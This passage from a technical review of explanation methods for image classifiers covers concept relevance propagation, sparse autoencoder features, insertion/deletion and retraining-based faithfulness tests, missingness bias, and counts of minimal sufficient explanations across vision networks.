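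The measured interaction also depends on the choice of output. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* suggests the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the confidence in the correct class. For the two patches that add equally to the goldfinch score, the interaction measured on confidence is −0.91 when each adds 10 (alternatives) and 0.70 when each adds 5 (joint requirements). On log-odds, it is 0 in both cases because the patches' contributions add. An AND-OR model built on log-odds can therefore miss alternatives that a search for MSEs would find.

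### One heatmap for each internal feature

Interactions and MSEs, like the heatmaps of the two fox species, do not show what a network detected in a patch. Concept-based methods address this by splitting the heatmap into a separate one for each feature inside the network.

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, start from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the kind of backward pass that Chefer and colleagues combine with gradients. If unit $j$ has relevance $R_j$, each unit $i$ that feeds into it receives

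$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of $i$ to $j$ and $z_j$ is the total of all contributions to $j$. Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) stops at a chosen layer, keeps the relevance of one filter, sets that of all the others to zero, and then continues back to the pixels. If three filters account for 5, 3 and 2 points of a class score of 10, their maps have those totals, and adding the maps together gives the ordinary LRP heatmap.

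A person can find out what a filter detects by looking at images in which the filter contributed strongly to a prediction. For a photograph of a northern flicker, a woodpecker, the ordinary heatmap mainly marked the head. The separate maps linked the head to filters that the researchers named "red spot" and "black eyes", and the body to two filters for dots. The dots contributed most to the prediction. The researchers describe the names as their subjective reading of the example images.

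Achtibat and colleagues tested CRP on people recruited online, 25 for each type of explanation. They trained one network to rely on a black border around the picture and another not to, and asked participants whether the border had affected a prediction. Participants shown CRP explanations recognised the border's influence 89.1% of the time and correctly ruled it out 72.6% of the time. The figures were 74.9% and 52.6% for Grad-CAM, and 53.7% and 49.7% for integrated gradients, which is close to guessing. Participants rated CRP lowest for clarity. The CRP display also included example images, which the single heatmaps lacked, so the study does not show how much the separate maps helped.

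### Four maps for a basketball game

One filter may serve several purposes. Achtibat and colleagues found a filter in a VGG network that responded to thin white characters in watermarks, to a puma's whiskers and to spider webs. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022) therefore looks for useful combinations of filters.

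Let $a$ be the list of a layer's activations, and let $c$ hold the relevance of each unit divided by its activation. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the layer's total relevance. Chormai and colleagues rotate the coordinates with an orthogonal matrix, divide its columns into blocks $U_1, \dots, U_K$, and give each block, or subspace, the relevance

$$R_k = (U_k^\top a)^\top (U_k^\top c)$$

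In a layer with two units, where $a = (3, 1)$ and $c = (1, 2)$, the units contribute 3 and 2, which add up to 5. After a 45-degree rotation, the two new directions contribute 6 and −1, which also add up to 5. Every rotation preserves the total, even a random one, so a correct total is no evidence that the maps correspond to meaningful concepts.

The rotation has to be chosen so that the subspaces are meaningful. To find such a rotation, the researchers took 500 training images of each class, recorded activations at 20 random positions in each image, and searched for subspaces that were highly relevant on some of the images, with the relevance fairly balanced between subspaces. For a photograph that a VGG-16 network classified as "basketball", the four resulting maps marked the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball.

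Chormai and colleagues tested whether the maps marked different evidence by removing patches according to all four maps at once and measuring how quickly the class score fell. Lower results are better. On one VGG-16 network, the ordinary heatmap scored 5.97, four random subspaces scored 4.07 and the learned ones scored 2.81. More than half of the improvement therefore came from splitting the map, even at random, probably because this spreads the removals over several places.

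The maps can also help correct a fault. The same network used Chinese characters in watermarks as evidence for "carton", and one of its four subspaces captured them. When the researchers added such watermarks to 25% of the images from similar classes, accuracy fell from about 82% to 76%. Subtracting the subspace's above-average relevance from the "carton" score recovered 3.6 percentage points without retraining, compared with 4.8 points from retraining the last layer.

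The basketball maps do not show whether the ball alone would have been enough. Two concepts with equal contributions may be alternatives or may both be required, just like two patches with equal Shapley values. Finding out which requires an experiment. For example, Achtibat and colleagues took a photograph of a safe with a watermark and switched off the 20 filters most relevant to the watermark, one after another. The filters had supported the answer "safe" but were not decisive, so the network must have had other evidence for it.

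### Sparse autoencoders

Networks appear to store more features than they have units, in which case no rotation of a layer can separate them all. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that describes a layer's activations $x$ with a much longer list of features $z$, most of them zero for any given input:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d z + b_d$$

Training adjusts the weights $W$ and biases $b$ to make the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ while penalising large values in $z$.

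In *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on CLIP, a vision transformer that had learned to match images with captions. The SAE turns the 768 numbers for each square of the image into 49,152 features. Every feature has a value at each of the 196 squares, so each feature has its own map. One feature marked yellow flowers, and another responded to the printed word "milk".

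These maps show where a feature is active, which may not be where its evidence is, because self-attention has already mixed information between squares. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) describe a feature they call "despair" that was most active on a patch of background. They traced its activity back to spilled pills and a frowning face elsewhere in the picture. They also inspected 100 features in each layer of a larger CLIP model and judged about 14% of those in layer 22 to be displaced in this way. When they inserted squares into a blank image, the squares chosen by tracing restored a feature's activity better than the squares where it had been most active.

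*From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026), by the same group, extends this tracing to convolutional networks. It criticises CRP for starting from a class score, which produces a separate view for each class instead of a single account of what a feature means across all images.

Maps can also be hard to read because an ordinary SAE processes each square of the image independently. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) shows features that cover only scattered parts of the grass or staircase they represent, and changes the training to favour connected areas. Connected maps look more plausible but are not necessarily more faithful to what the model computes.

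### Switching features off

Lim and colleagues replaced CLIP's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured accuracy on ImageNet. Accuracy was 68.25% for the original network, 64.82% with all the features on and 0.1% with all of them off. Switching off the features most often active for a class greatly reduced accuracy, while switching off the same number of random features had little effect until the number was large. In *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026), one type of SAE gave 7.91% accuracy with a single feature on, 39.73% with ten, 55.32% with 50 and 64.74% with all 49,152. So a few dozen features carry most of the information needed to classify an image, but one is rarely enough.

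Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, edit one feature at a time. They record the difference between the real activations and the SAE's reconstruction, change the feature, reconstruct the activations again and add the difference back, so that reconstruction errors do not affect the result. When they suppressed a feature for blue feathers in a photograph of a blue jay, the prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. This clearly shows that one feature can decide a prediction, but the researchers chose the example and found their features by manual exploration.

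A more systematic test in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) gave a different result. Sharma trained an SAE on a ConvNeXt network that recognises 70 families of aircraft, selected eight features, including ones for landing gear and cabin windows, and tested each on the 50 patches where it was most active.

| Change to the picture or network | Mean drop in raw class score | Predictions that changed |
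|---|---|---|
| Blur the patch | 0.48 | 1.5% |
| Blur the patch and its neighbours | 4.50 | 22.0% |
| Blur a random area of the same size | 1.07 | 4.5% |
| Switch off the feature everywhere | 0.10 | 0% |

The features led to regions that mattered, but the network did not depend on any single feature. Blurring a region affects every feature that uses it, whereas switching off one feature leaves the rest intact. Sharma suggests switching off groups of related features, which would show whether they can substitute for one another. The study covers only eight hand-picked features in one convolutional network, so the contrast with the blue jay may partly reflect the choice of features or the type of network.

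### Naming the features

An SAE does not label its features. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tested whether verbal descriptions capture them. They gave a language model captions of image patches, along with a feature's activity on each patch, and had it propose a description of what the feature detected. The model then used that description to predict the feature's activity in other images. They scored the description by the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

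Across 27 combinations of SAE, vision network and dataset, average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, although the SAEs reproduced 89% to 99% of the variation in the activations. Accurate reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone can name the features. Some scores may be low because the captions left out visual detail. In a survey, the language model's scores correlated with people's at 0.62, but the survey used only 14 images, so the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 0.13 to 0.87.

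Checking a concept's name properly is difficult for images because it often requires pairs of pictures that differ in a single attribute, such as the same bird with a different wing colour (*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, 2026).

### How the methods compare

| | Do the parts add up to the output? | Do they show alternatives? | Does someone have to name features? |
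|---|---|---|---|
| MSEs | No | Yes, between sets of patches | No |
| Interactions | Yes, for every masked picture if the list is complete | Yes, but the result depends on the output scale | No |
| CRP and subspace maps | Yes, to the raw class score for the full picture | No | Yes |
| SAE feature maps | No, the features only approximate a layer's activations | No | Yes |

Concept maps and MSEs provide different information, so a reader who wants to know both what the network detected and whether it was needed has to combine them with further experiments. Searching for alternatives among concepts would mean switching off combinations of features, and the number of combinations grows as quickly for features as for patches.

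## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Researchers usually test heatmaps, MSEs and concept maps by changing the picture and checking whether the network responds as the explanation implies. They do this because they have no known right answer to compare the explanation with. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that anyone who already knew what mattered to the network would not need to estimate it.

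### Insertion and deletion scores

The insertion and deletion scores of Petsiuk and colleagues both use a heatmap to put the patches or pixels in order, most important first. For deletion, an experimenter replaces them with the baseline in that order and records the confidence after each step. For insertion, the experimenter starts from the baseline and restores them in the same order. With $N$ for all $n$ patches and $S_k$ for the first $k$ in the order, the scores are

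$$\text{Insertion} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{f_c(S_{k-1}) + f_c(S_k)}{2}, \qquad \text{Deletion} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{f_c(N \setminus S_{k-1}) + f_c(N \setminus S_k)}{2}$$

Each score is the area under a curve that plots the classifier's confidence against the share of the image changed. A good map has a high insertion score and a low deletion score.

Suppose a picture of a bus has five patches, and the classifier needs only the front or the rear of the bus to answer confidently. One heatmap ranks the patches front, door, road, rear, sky, and another ranks them front, rear, door, road, sky. The table gives invented confidences after each step.

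| Map and test | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front first, insertion | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Front first, deletion | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| Front and rear first, insertion | 0.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Front and rear first, deletion | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.33 |

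For the first row, the averages of neighbouring values are 0.45, 0.90, 0.925, 0.975 and 1.00. They add up to 4.25, and dividing by 5 gives 0.85.

The two maps have similar insertion scores, but the first map's deletion score is twice as high. The front of the bus is sufficient, but removing it hardly matters while the rear is visible, as happened with the school bus. A poor deletion score can therefore mean that a map marked the wrong place or only one of several right places. A good insertion score suggests the latter.

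Petsiuk and colleagues use different baselines for the insertion and deletion tests. For insertion, they add pixels to a blurred copy of the picture, because pixels on a plain canvas create sharp edges that the network may misclassify as an object. For deletion, they replace pixels with a constant colour, because a good classifier can often infer the contents of a small blurred area from its surroundings. Part of any mismatch between a map's two scores may therefore come from the baselines.

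### Masks that break the picture

A map can get a good deletion score without marking what the network used, because almost any change that disrupts the image enough lowers confidence. For example, a few thin grey lines across a bus might make its windows look like the bars of a cage, which would lower confidence in "school bus" even though nearly all of the bus is still visible. Insertion is less prone to this problem because the visible pixels have to produce one particular class out of 1,000.

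Li compares such masks to adversarial examples, which are images changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network give a wrong answer. Fine grids make the problem worse because they allow more ways to break up a picture. To avoid it, his group added random noise at each step of the search and penalised masks that change abruptly between pixels of similar colour. On a 7 by 7 grid, their method, iGOS++, scored 73% on insertion, compared with 66% for earlier methods. The gain was larger on finer grids. Li concludes that insertion is much more important than deletion.

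Some of that gain is to be expected, because iGOS++ searches for masks that do well on the test. Rawal and colleagues point out that a method such as SHAP or LIME can get a perfect score by definition if the perturbation is chosen to suit it. MSEs raise a similar concern, because the search selects them for high confidence on masked images.

*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) and *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) argue that deletion is a better test than insertion because it examines the network's behaviour near the real picture, while insertion starts from an arbitrary image far from any photograph. The first paper adds that insertion favours spread-out maps and deletion favours sharp ones. It reports that its own method does best on deletion and RISE does best on insertion. In the second paper, RISE had insertion scores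 of 0.44 to 0.55 on 2,000 ImageNet images, compared with 0.31 to 0.37 for the better version of the paper's own method.

When an image has several regions that are each sufficient for the classifier's prediction, the insertion score shows whether the map marks at least one of them, and the deletion score shows how much evidence remains outside the marked area.

### Missingness bias

Both scores, like all MSEs, depend on how the network responds to pictures unlike those it was trained on. A network trained on whole photographs may respond more to 39 black patches than to the 10 visible ones. This objection applies to nearly all the evidence for multiple explanations.

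In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured how blacking out squares of 16 by 16 pixels in 10,000 ImageNet photographs changed a classifier's predictions. ResNet-50 classified a photograph of a flatworm as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which squares were missing. When a quarter of each photograph was hidden, the predictions that changed were mostly unrelated to the original ones. When half was hidden at random, the predictions shifted towards a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton.

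Answers changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least relevant squares first. They found the same bias in VGG-16, with other filler colours, and with squares of 32 by 32 pixels, the size of a patch on a 7 by 7 grid. The bias weakened only with very large squares.

This bias can make a deletion test useless. Jain and colleagues removed the squares that LIME ranked highest for ResNet-50. They repeated the test with LIME explanations of another ResNet-50 and of a transformer, and with a random ranking. Removing squares by any of the four rankings changed ResNet-50's answers at about the same rate. A mask found by Fong and Vedaldi's method, the forerunner of I-GOS, also did no better than random.

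With vision transformers, an experimenter can hide squares without using filler. The network turns each square into a token and adds its position, and the experimenter then drops the tokens of the hidden squares. When tokens were dropped, a small transformer usually kept its original answer or gave a related one, such as "sea slug" for the flatworm. Its own LIME explanation now did better in the deletion test than the other three rankings. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows more photographs that transformers classify correctly with tokens missing, while ResNet-50 misclassifies the masked versions.

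A transformer that receives only a few tokens is still getting unusual input. To test whether this matters, Jain and colleagues trained another transformer with half of its tokens missing, and it behaved much like the original. The transformer design itself also helps, because even with black squares the transformer was much less biased than ResNet-50.

For convolutional networks, the usual alternative to a black baseline is a blurred one. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, MSEs of a given size explained more images with blurring than with black. Shitole and colleagues attribute this to the false edges around black areas. Jain and colleagues also found less bias with blurring, but they could still roughly recognise some completely blurred images, so the blur may leak evidence.

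Li checks that confidence on the blurred image alone is near zero, which reduces this risk but does not remove it. A blurred yellow block may not raise confidence in "school bus" by itself but may still do so when a sharp wheel appears next to it. The smaller MSEs could therefore come from less distortion, more leakage or both. The comparison also covers only the size of the MSEs, so it does not show whether the same regions are sufficient with both baselines.

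Missingness bias probably makes black-baseline searches miss real alternatives more often than it makes them find false ones, because it usually moves the classifier's answer away from the correct class. The exceptions are classes that look like a pattern of black squares, such as crossword puzzles, where the mask itself could supply part of the evidence.

### Retraining and better fillers

Masked images would be less of a problem if the network had learned from similar ones, so Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain"). In both the training and test images, they replace the pixels that a heatmap ranks highest with the average colour, then train new networks from scratch. A better heatmap should cause a larger drop in accuracy. They tested 18 ways of ranking pixels on three photograph collections, removing between 10% and 90% of the pixels and training five ResNet-50 networks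 for each setting.

Retraining can make a large difference to accuracy when pixels are removed at random. The original network classified 76.68% of complete ImageNet images correctly, but only 0.5% when 90% of the pixels were missing. New networks trained on such images reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still contained a lot of information, and most of the original network's drop came from its unfamiliarity with images that had missing pixels.

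Plain gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation were no better than a random ranking. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps for several noisy copies of an image, was even worse than a single map. Squaring the maps before averaging them, or using their variance instead, did far better than random.

However, a retrained network may use different evidence from the network that the heatmap explains. Suppose a classifier can identify a class from either of two patches, and a heatmap correctly marks the one it used. If the experimenter hides that patch in every image, the retrained networks can learn to use the other. Accuracy would not fall, so ROAR would score the correct map as uninformative.

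Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend testing several levels of removal, because accuracy may drop sharply once the last redundant feature is gone. Such a drop would show that the images contain redundant evidence, but not that the original network used all of it.

In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) identify another flaw: the shape of the removed area can reveal the class. For example, if the task is to classify whether an object is on the left or right, a good heatmap marks the object, and removing it leaves a hole on the same side. A retrained network can then infer the class from the hole's position, so accuracy stays high and the good heatmap gets a bad score.

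They express this in terms of mutual information $I$, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For the class $C$, the mask $M$ and the filled-in image $x'$,

$$I(x'; C) = I(x'; C \mid M) + I(M; C) - I(M; C \mid x')$$

The left side is what a new network could learn about the class from the filled-in image. The first term on the right is the contribution of the remaining pixels, which the test should measure. The second term is what the mask's shape reveals about the class. The third term can cancel the second, but it is zero if the image shows exactly where the mask was, as it does when the filler is a reserved colour.

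Rong and colleagues' remedy, ROAD ("remove and debias"), fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus some noise, which makes the mask hard to detect. The rankings of explanation methods then depend less on whether the most or least important pixels are removed first. Rong and colleagues also found that they could skip retraining without significantly changing the results, which saved up to 99% of the computation and let them test the original network.

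*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds that both ROAR and ROAD favour blurrier maps, which could distort a comparison between coarse and fine ones. ROAD's filler is also less suitable for MSEs. When most of the picture is missing, many hidden pixels have no visible neighbours, so the filled area would probably look much like a heavy blur.

### Randomised networks and object outlines

The parameter-randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues needs no masking. It replaces the network's learned parameters with random numbers, which should change the map. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to relatives of Grad-CAM. Some methods build a map from the main patterns in a layer's activations without using the class score. Randomising the classifier head, the final part of the network that turns features into class scores, barely changed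 their maps, so these maps cannot show why the network chose one class over another.

MSEs should pass this test almost automatically because their definition depends on the network's output, so passing is weak evidence in their favour. Passing does not show that a search has found all the MSEs, or that the network would respond to the same regions with a different baseline.

Many papers instead compare heatmaps with the location of the object. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest value lies inside a hand-drawn box around the object. Li's group had used ExcitationBP, which did well on this test but turned out to be unreliable. Li explains that some gradient-based maps mark strong edges whatever the network has learned, and objects usually have strong edges, so these maps can score well.

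Location scores also use the same target region for every network. Rawal and colleagues note that several networks may detect the same object from different pixels, so scoring their maps against a single "correct" region hides differences that an explanation should show. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues report location scores, insertion and deletion scores, and randomisation tests separately, because a map can do well on one measure and badly on another.

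The pointing game is especially uninformative about multiple explanations because it uses only the highest point of each map. Maps that highlight the front of a bus, the rear, or both could all score a hit.

### Sufficient pixels that look meaningless

A region can be enough for a network to classify an image without containing anything a person would recognise. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) applied backward selection to single pixels, following Carter's earlier work on sufficient input subsets. They used CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, and kept only the 5% of pixels in each image that the search would have removed last, leaving about 51 pixels scattered over a blank background.

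The original networks classified these remnants almost as accurately as the full photographs. Four people averaged 19.2% accuracy on 100 of them, compared with 10% for guessing. Their average rose to 40.0% when the images kept 30% of their pixels and to 68.2% when they kept half.

To test whether the remaining pixels carried a real statistical signal, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on those pixels alone. The table gives accuracy on the test images, in per cent.

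| Images | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full images, original networks | 92.5 | 95.2 | 93.7 |
| Selected 5%, original networks | 92.5 | 94.8 | 93.3 |
| Selected 5%, new networks | 92.5 | 95.0 | 92.6 |
| Random 5%, original networks | 10.0 | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| Random 5%, new networks | 50.3 | 51.3 | 53.7 |

They conclude that the selected pixels contain valid signals that generalise from the training images to the test images, and that the networks' confidence does not come just from how they handle masked images.

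The accuracy of the new networks probably overstates that signal. In both the training and test images, the pixels were selected to support the original network's answer, so the selection itself can reveal that answer. This resembles the leak that Rong and colleagues describe. Results from networks of different designs fit this explanation. New ResNet20 networks reached 94.9% on pixels selected using a ResNet18, although ResNet20 reaches only 92.5% on full images. New ResNet18 networks reached just 92.5% on pixels selected using a ResNet20. In all six combinations, the new networks' accuracy was within two percentage points of the accuracy of the network used to select the pixels.

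Random pixels give cleaner evidence of what networks can learn from sparse pixels, because no network was used to select them. New networks classified about half of the images correctly from a random 5% of the pixels, and Hooker and colleagues reported 63.53% accuracy from a random 10% of the pixels in ImageNet images. Sparse pixels therefore contain a signal that networks can learn, but it is weaker than the accuracy on the selected pixels suggests.

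The selected pixels also worked poorly for other networks trained on full images. One ResNet18 classified the pixels selected for it with 94.8% accuracy, but another ResNet18 trained in the same way classified those pixels with only 25.8% accuracy. Many different sets of pixels can apparently support the same answer, and each trained network responds to a different set.

On ImageNet, Inception-v3 needed on average 9% of the pixels to reach 90% confidence. These pixels were often outside the object. They were mostly on the edge of the plate and the table for a pizza, and in the sky for a traffic light. New networks trained on a selected 10% of the pixels reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with 77.2% for the original network on full images.

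Carter and colleagues argue that a faithful explanation of such a network should show the meaningless pixels, even if people would find an outline of the object more convincing. Their results are also a reason for caution about MSEs on a coarse grid, because a patch that shows a goldfinch's head may be sufficient for reasons unrelated to the head.

The insertion test has the same weakness. A map that ranked the selected pixels first would get an excellent insertion score, because a small share of the picture would restore nearly all of the classifier's confidence. Insertion is harder to exploit than deletion, but a search over single pixels can still exploit it.

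### How the choice of test changes the result

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* compares several versions of the deletion test on one vision transformer, which classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. The researchers hid patches by filling them with a very dark value, a very bright one or the lowest value in each scan, or by attention masking, which excludes a patch from the transformer's computation. The table gives some of the deletion scores for 116 test scans. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that does not average the gradients, and gradient attention rollout adds gradients to ordinary rollout.

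| Ranking of patches | Dark | Lowest value | Bright | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With the dark filler, all the methods scored about the same as a random ranking, and HiResCAM was slightly worse. All three maps in the table were clearly better than random when attention masking was used instead. A researcher who had used only the dark filler could have concluded that none of the heatmaps was faithful. The random score of 0.355 is close to one third, the average confidence a three-class network would have with no information. This suggests that the first few dark patches disrupted the network wherever they were placed.

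The paper emphasises that the order of the methods also changed, but the evidence for this is weaker. Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout were the best two with every filler, and the differences between them were smaller than the uncertainty. With attention masking, Grad-CAM had the better insertion score (0.637 against 0.621) and rollout did better on deletion over the first 30% of patches (0.110 against 0.117), but the confidence intervals overlapped in both comparisons. The scores of another method, GMAR, also differ between two of the paper's tables, at about 0.41 in one and 0.45 in the other, for what seems to be the same test.

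Gradient attention rollout, which makes a separate map for each class, had a deletion score of 0.336 (lower is better). Ordinary attention rollout, which makes the same map for every class, did much worse, at 0.413. When the researchers averaged the gradient-based maps over the three classes, the score of gradient attention rollout rose to 0.409, so nearly all of its advantage had come from information about the class. Grad-CAM's score rose to 0.475.

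The classifier was right for only 57% of the test scans, and the study covers one network and one task. The methods may rank differently on other networks. The effect of the dark filler is more likely to generalize, since Jain and colleagues found the same problem with black squares in ResNet-50.

### Scoring a set of maps

Insertion and deletion need a single ranking of patches, which a list of MSEs does not provide. Ranking patches by how many MSEs contain them would discard information about which patches work together, so a set of maps needs different tests.

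Shitole and colleagues compared the size of regions at a fixed confidence. The comparison favoured their beam search, which had selected its patches by testing them on the same network with the same baseline. It would be fairer to select regions with one baseline and check them with another, or to drop tokens if the network is a transformer.

One can also count distinct regions, and the count is most reliable when the regions share no patches. Tests of several maps at once also need a random control, such as the random subspaces that Chormai and colleagues used.

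Coverage, the share of an image's sufficient regions that a method finds, is harder to measure. Shitole and colleagues considered a narrower kind of coverage when choosing which three MSEs to display, but rejected it because a redundant selection can also cover most of a redundant list. That measure would have compared the selection only with the regions their search had found, so it could not have revealed regions the search had missed. Their published experiments do not measure what share of all the sufficient regions the search finds.

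An experimenter can check for missed MSEs by hiding all the regions a method has found and running the classifier on the rest of the image. If the confidence ratio is still at least 0.9, the rest contains at least one more MSE. If the ratio is lower, the list may still be incomplete, because the missing MSEs may overlap with those already found. Backward selection uses the same idea to decide when to stop.

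Researchers could check the search on a coarser grid, where they could find every MSE by testing every possible mask, and then compare the search's list with the full one. A grid of 4 by 4 patches has 65,536 possible masks. Jain and colleagues report that ResNet-50 processes 128 images in 0.039 seconds on one graphics processor. At that speed, testing every mask would take about 20 seconds per photograph on a 4 by 4 grid and nearly three hours on a 5 by 5 grid. A 7 by 7 grid would take too long to be practical.

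The most direct test is whether a set of maps predicts the network's confidence on masks that the search has not tried. Shitole and colleagues tested this in their user study, but only for ten photographs. Research on interactions has automated the test by comparing a short list of interactions with the network's outputs on all masked versions of an input. For MSEs, a program could predict a confident answer whenever at least one listed MSE is fully visible. For a heatmap, it could add up the scores of the visible patches and predict a confident answer if the total exceeds the threshold that works best.

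The choice of masks would strongly affect the result. Classifier D, which needs the head and tail of the same bird, outputs 1 for seven of the 16 possible masks. Its two MSEs predict all 16 outputs correctly. A heatmap that scores the four patches equally can seem almost as good, because predicting 1 whenever at least three patches are visible gives 14 correct outputs. The two errors are the masks that show one whole bird and hide the other, so the heatmap is right for only four of the six masks with two visible patches. A fair test should therefore report results separately for each number of visible patches and include enough masks that show one sufficient region while hiding another.

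## What sets of explanations show about how models decide

MSEs describe how a network classifies one photograph. Jiang and colleagues collected them for 5,000 photographs and 13 networks to find out whether networks with different designs decide in different ways. They counted the MSEs and the smaller sets of patches that still preserve much of a network's confidence.

### Counting sub-explanations

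A sub-explanation is a set of patches left after removing some patches from an MSE. A program finds sub-explanations by removing one patch at a time, as in a structured attention graph, and stops removing patches from a set once the classifier's confidence falls below 50% of its confidence on the full image. It then counts the sets that keep at least 80%, 70%, 60% or 50% of that confidence. No sub-explanation can reach 90%, because the MSE would then not be minimal.

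In the invented six-patch picture, whose MSEs are $abc$, $de$ and $cf$, the only sub-explanation at the 50% level is $ab$, with a confidence of 0.55.

The table shows results for seven of the networks, with a blurred baseline. One is a ResNet-50 trained with more modern data augmentation, which alters the training pictures in more varied ways. ConvNeXt-T is a convolutional network that uses some design ideas from transformers. DeiT-S is a plain vision transformer, and its distilled version was also trained to imitate a convolutional network's outputs.

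| Network | MSEs per image | Patches per MSE | Sub-explanations, 80% level | Sub-explanations, 50% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 6.93 | 7.17 | 27 | 330 |
| ResNet-50 | 6.76 | 7.28 | 54 | 297 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 11.01 | 5.94 | 89 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 10.28 | 6.14 | 980 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | 8.90 | 8.01 | 222 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S | 8.95 | 7.72 | 72 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, distilled | 10.22 | 5.77 | 58 | 468 |

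Jiang and colleagues call a network disjunctive if any one of several small sets of patches is enough for a confident answer, like a logical OR. The distilled DeiT-S fits this description. It has many small MSEs, so it can use another set when something hides part of the image. But it has few sub-explanations, so it loses confidence quickly when patches are removed from any one set.

A compositional network adds up evidence from many patches, so losing some of them lowers its confidence but may not change its answer. Swin-T has larger MSEs and thousands of sub-explanations. Among the invented classifiers, A is disjunctive because either patch is enough, and C is compositional because each patch contributes half of the output.

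A network can have many small MSEs and many sub-explanations, or few of either. ConvNeXt-T has many of both, with thousands of sub-explanations. VGG19 and the older ResNet-50 have few of either, and their MSEs are fairly large. Jiang and colleagues describe traditional convolutional networks as disjunctive, but in their results that description fits the newer ResNets better than VGG19 or the older ResNet-50.

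The contrast between transformers and convolutional networks also depends on the threshold. At the 80% level, DeiT-S has fewer sub-explanations than any of the three newer ResNets, which have between 89 and 194. It has more than they do only when the threshold is lowered to include sets that keep less of the original confidence.

All these figures are averages. Jiang and colleagues caution that any of the networks may use either strategy on a particular image, and that on many images the networks differ little.

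### How much of the difference comes from size

An MSE of $k$ patches has $2^k - 2$ smaller non-empty subsets, so each extra patch roughly doubles the number of possible sub-explanations. An MSE of six patches has at most 62, and one of eight has at most 254. A network with larger MSEs could therefore have more sub-explanations than another network even if its confidence falls just as quickly as patches are removed.

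To see how far size alone could explain the results, suppose that a network has $m$ MSEs per image, that each has the network's average size $k$, and that every smaller set inside them passes the 50% test. The count would then be $m(2^k - 2)$.

| Network | Count if all smaller sets passed | Reported count |
|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 980 | 330 |
| ResNet-50 | 1,040 | 297 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 700 | 5,360 |
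| Swin-T | 2,280 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S | 1,870 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, distilled | 540 | 468 |

Distillation reduced the number of sub-explanations for DeiT-S to about a fifth. The smaller MSEs could account for most of this reduction, since they reduce the number of possible sets to less than a third. MSE size explains much less of the gap between Swin-T and VGG19. Swin-T has 2.3 times as many possible sets as VGG19 by this calculation, but 22 times as many sub-explanations.

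For ConvNeXt-T, Swin-T and DeiT-S, the reported count is higher than the calculation allows. Either some of their MSEs are much larger than average, or the program counts some sets more than once. It could do so because it builds a tree by removing one patch at a time, and different orders of removal can lead to the same set. For example, an MSE of six patches contains 20 different sets of three, but there are 120 ways to reach them. The published description does not specify whether each set is counted once or once for every route.

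A few images with large MSEs could also dominate the mean. If 1% of the images each had one MSE of 20 patches, and half of that MSE's smaller subsets passed the 50% test, each of those images would have about 524,000 sub-explanations. Together they would add about 5,240 to the mean over all images, which is almost the whole figure for ConvNeXt-T.

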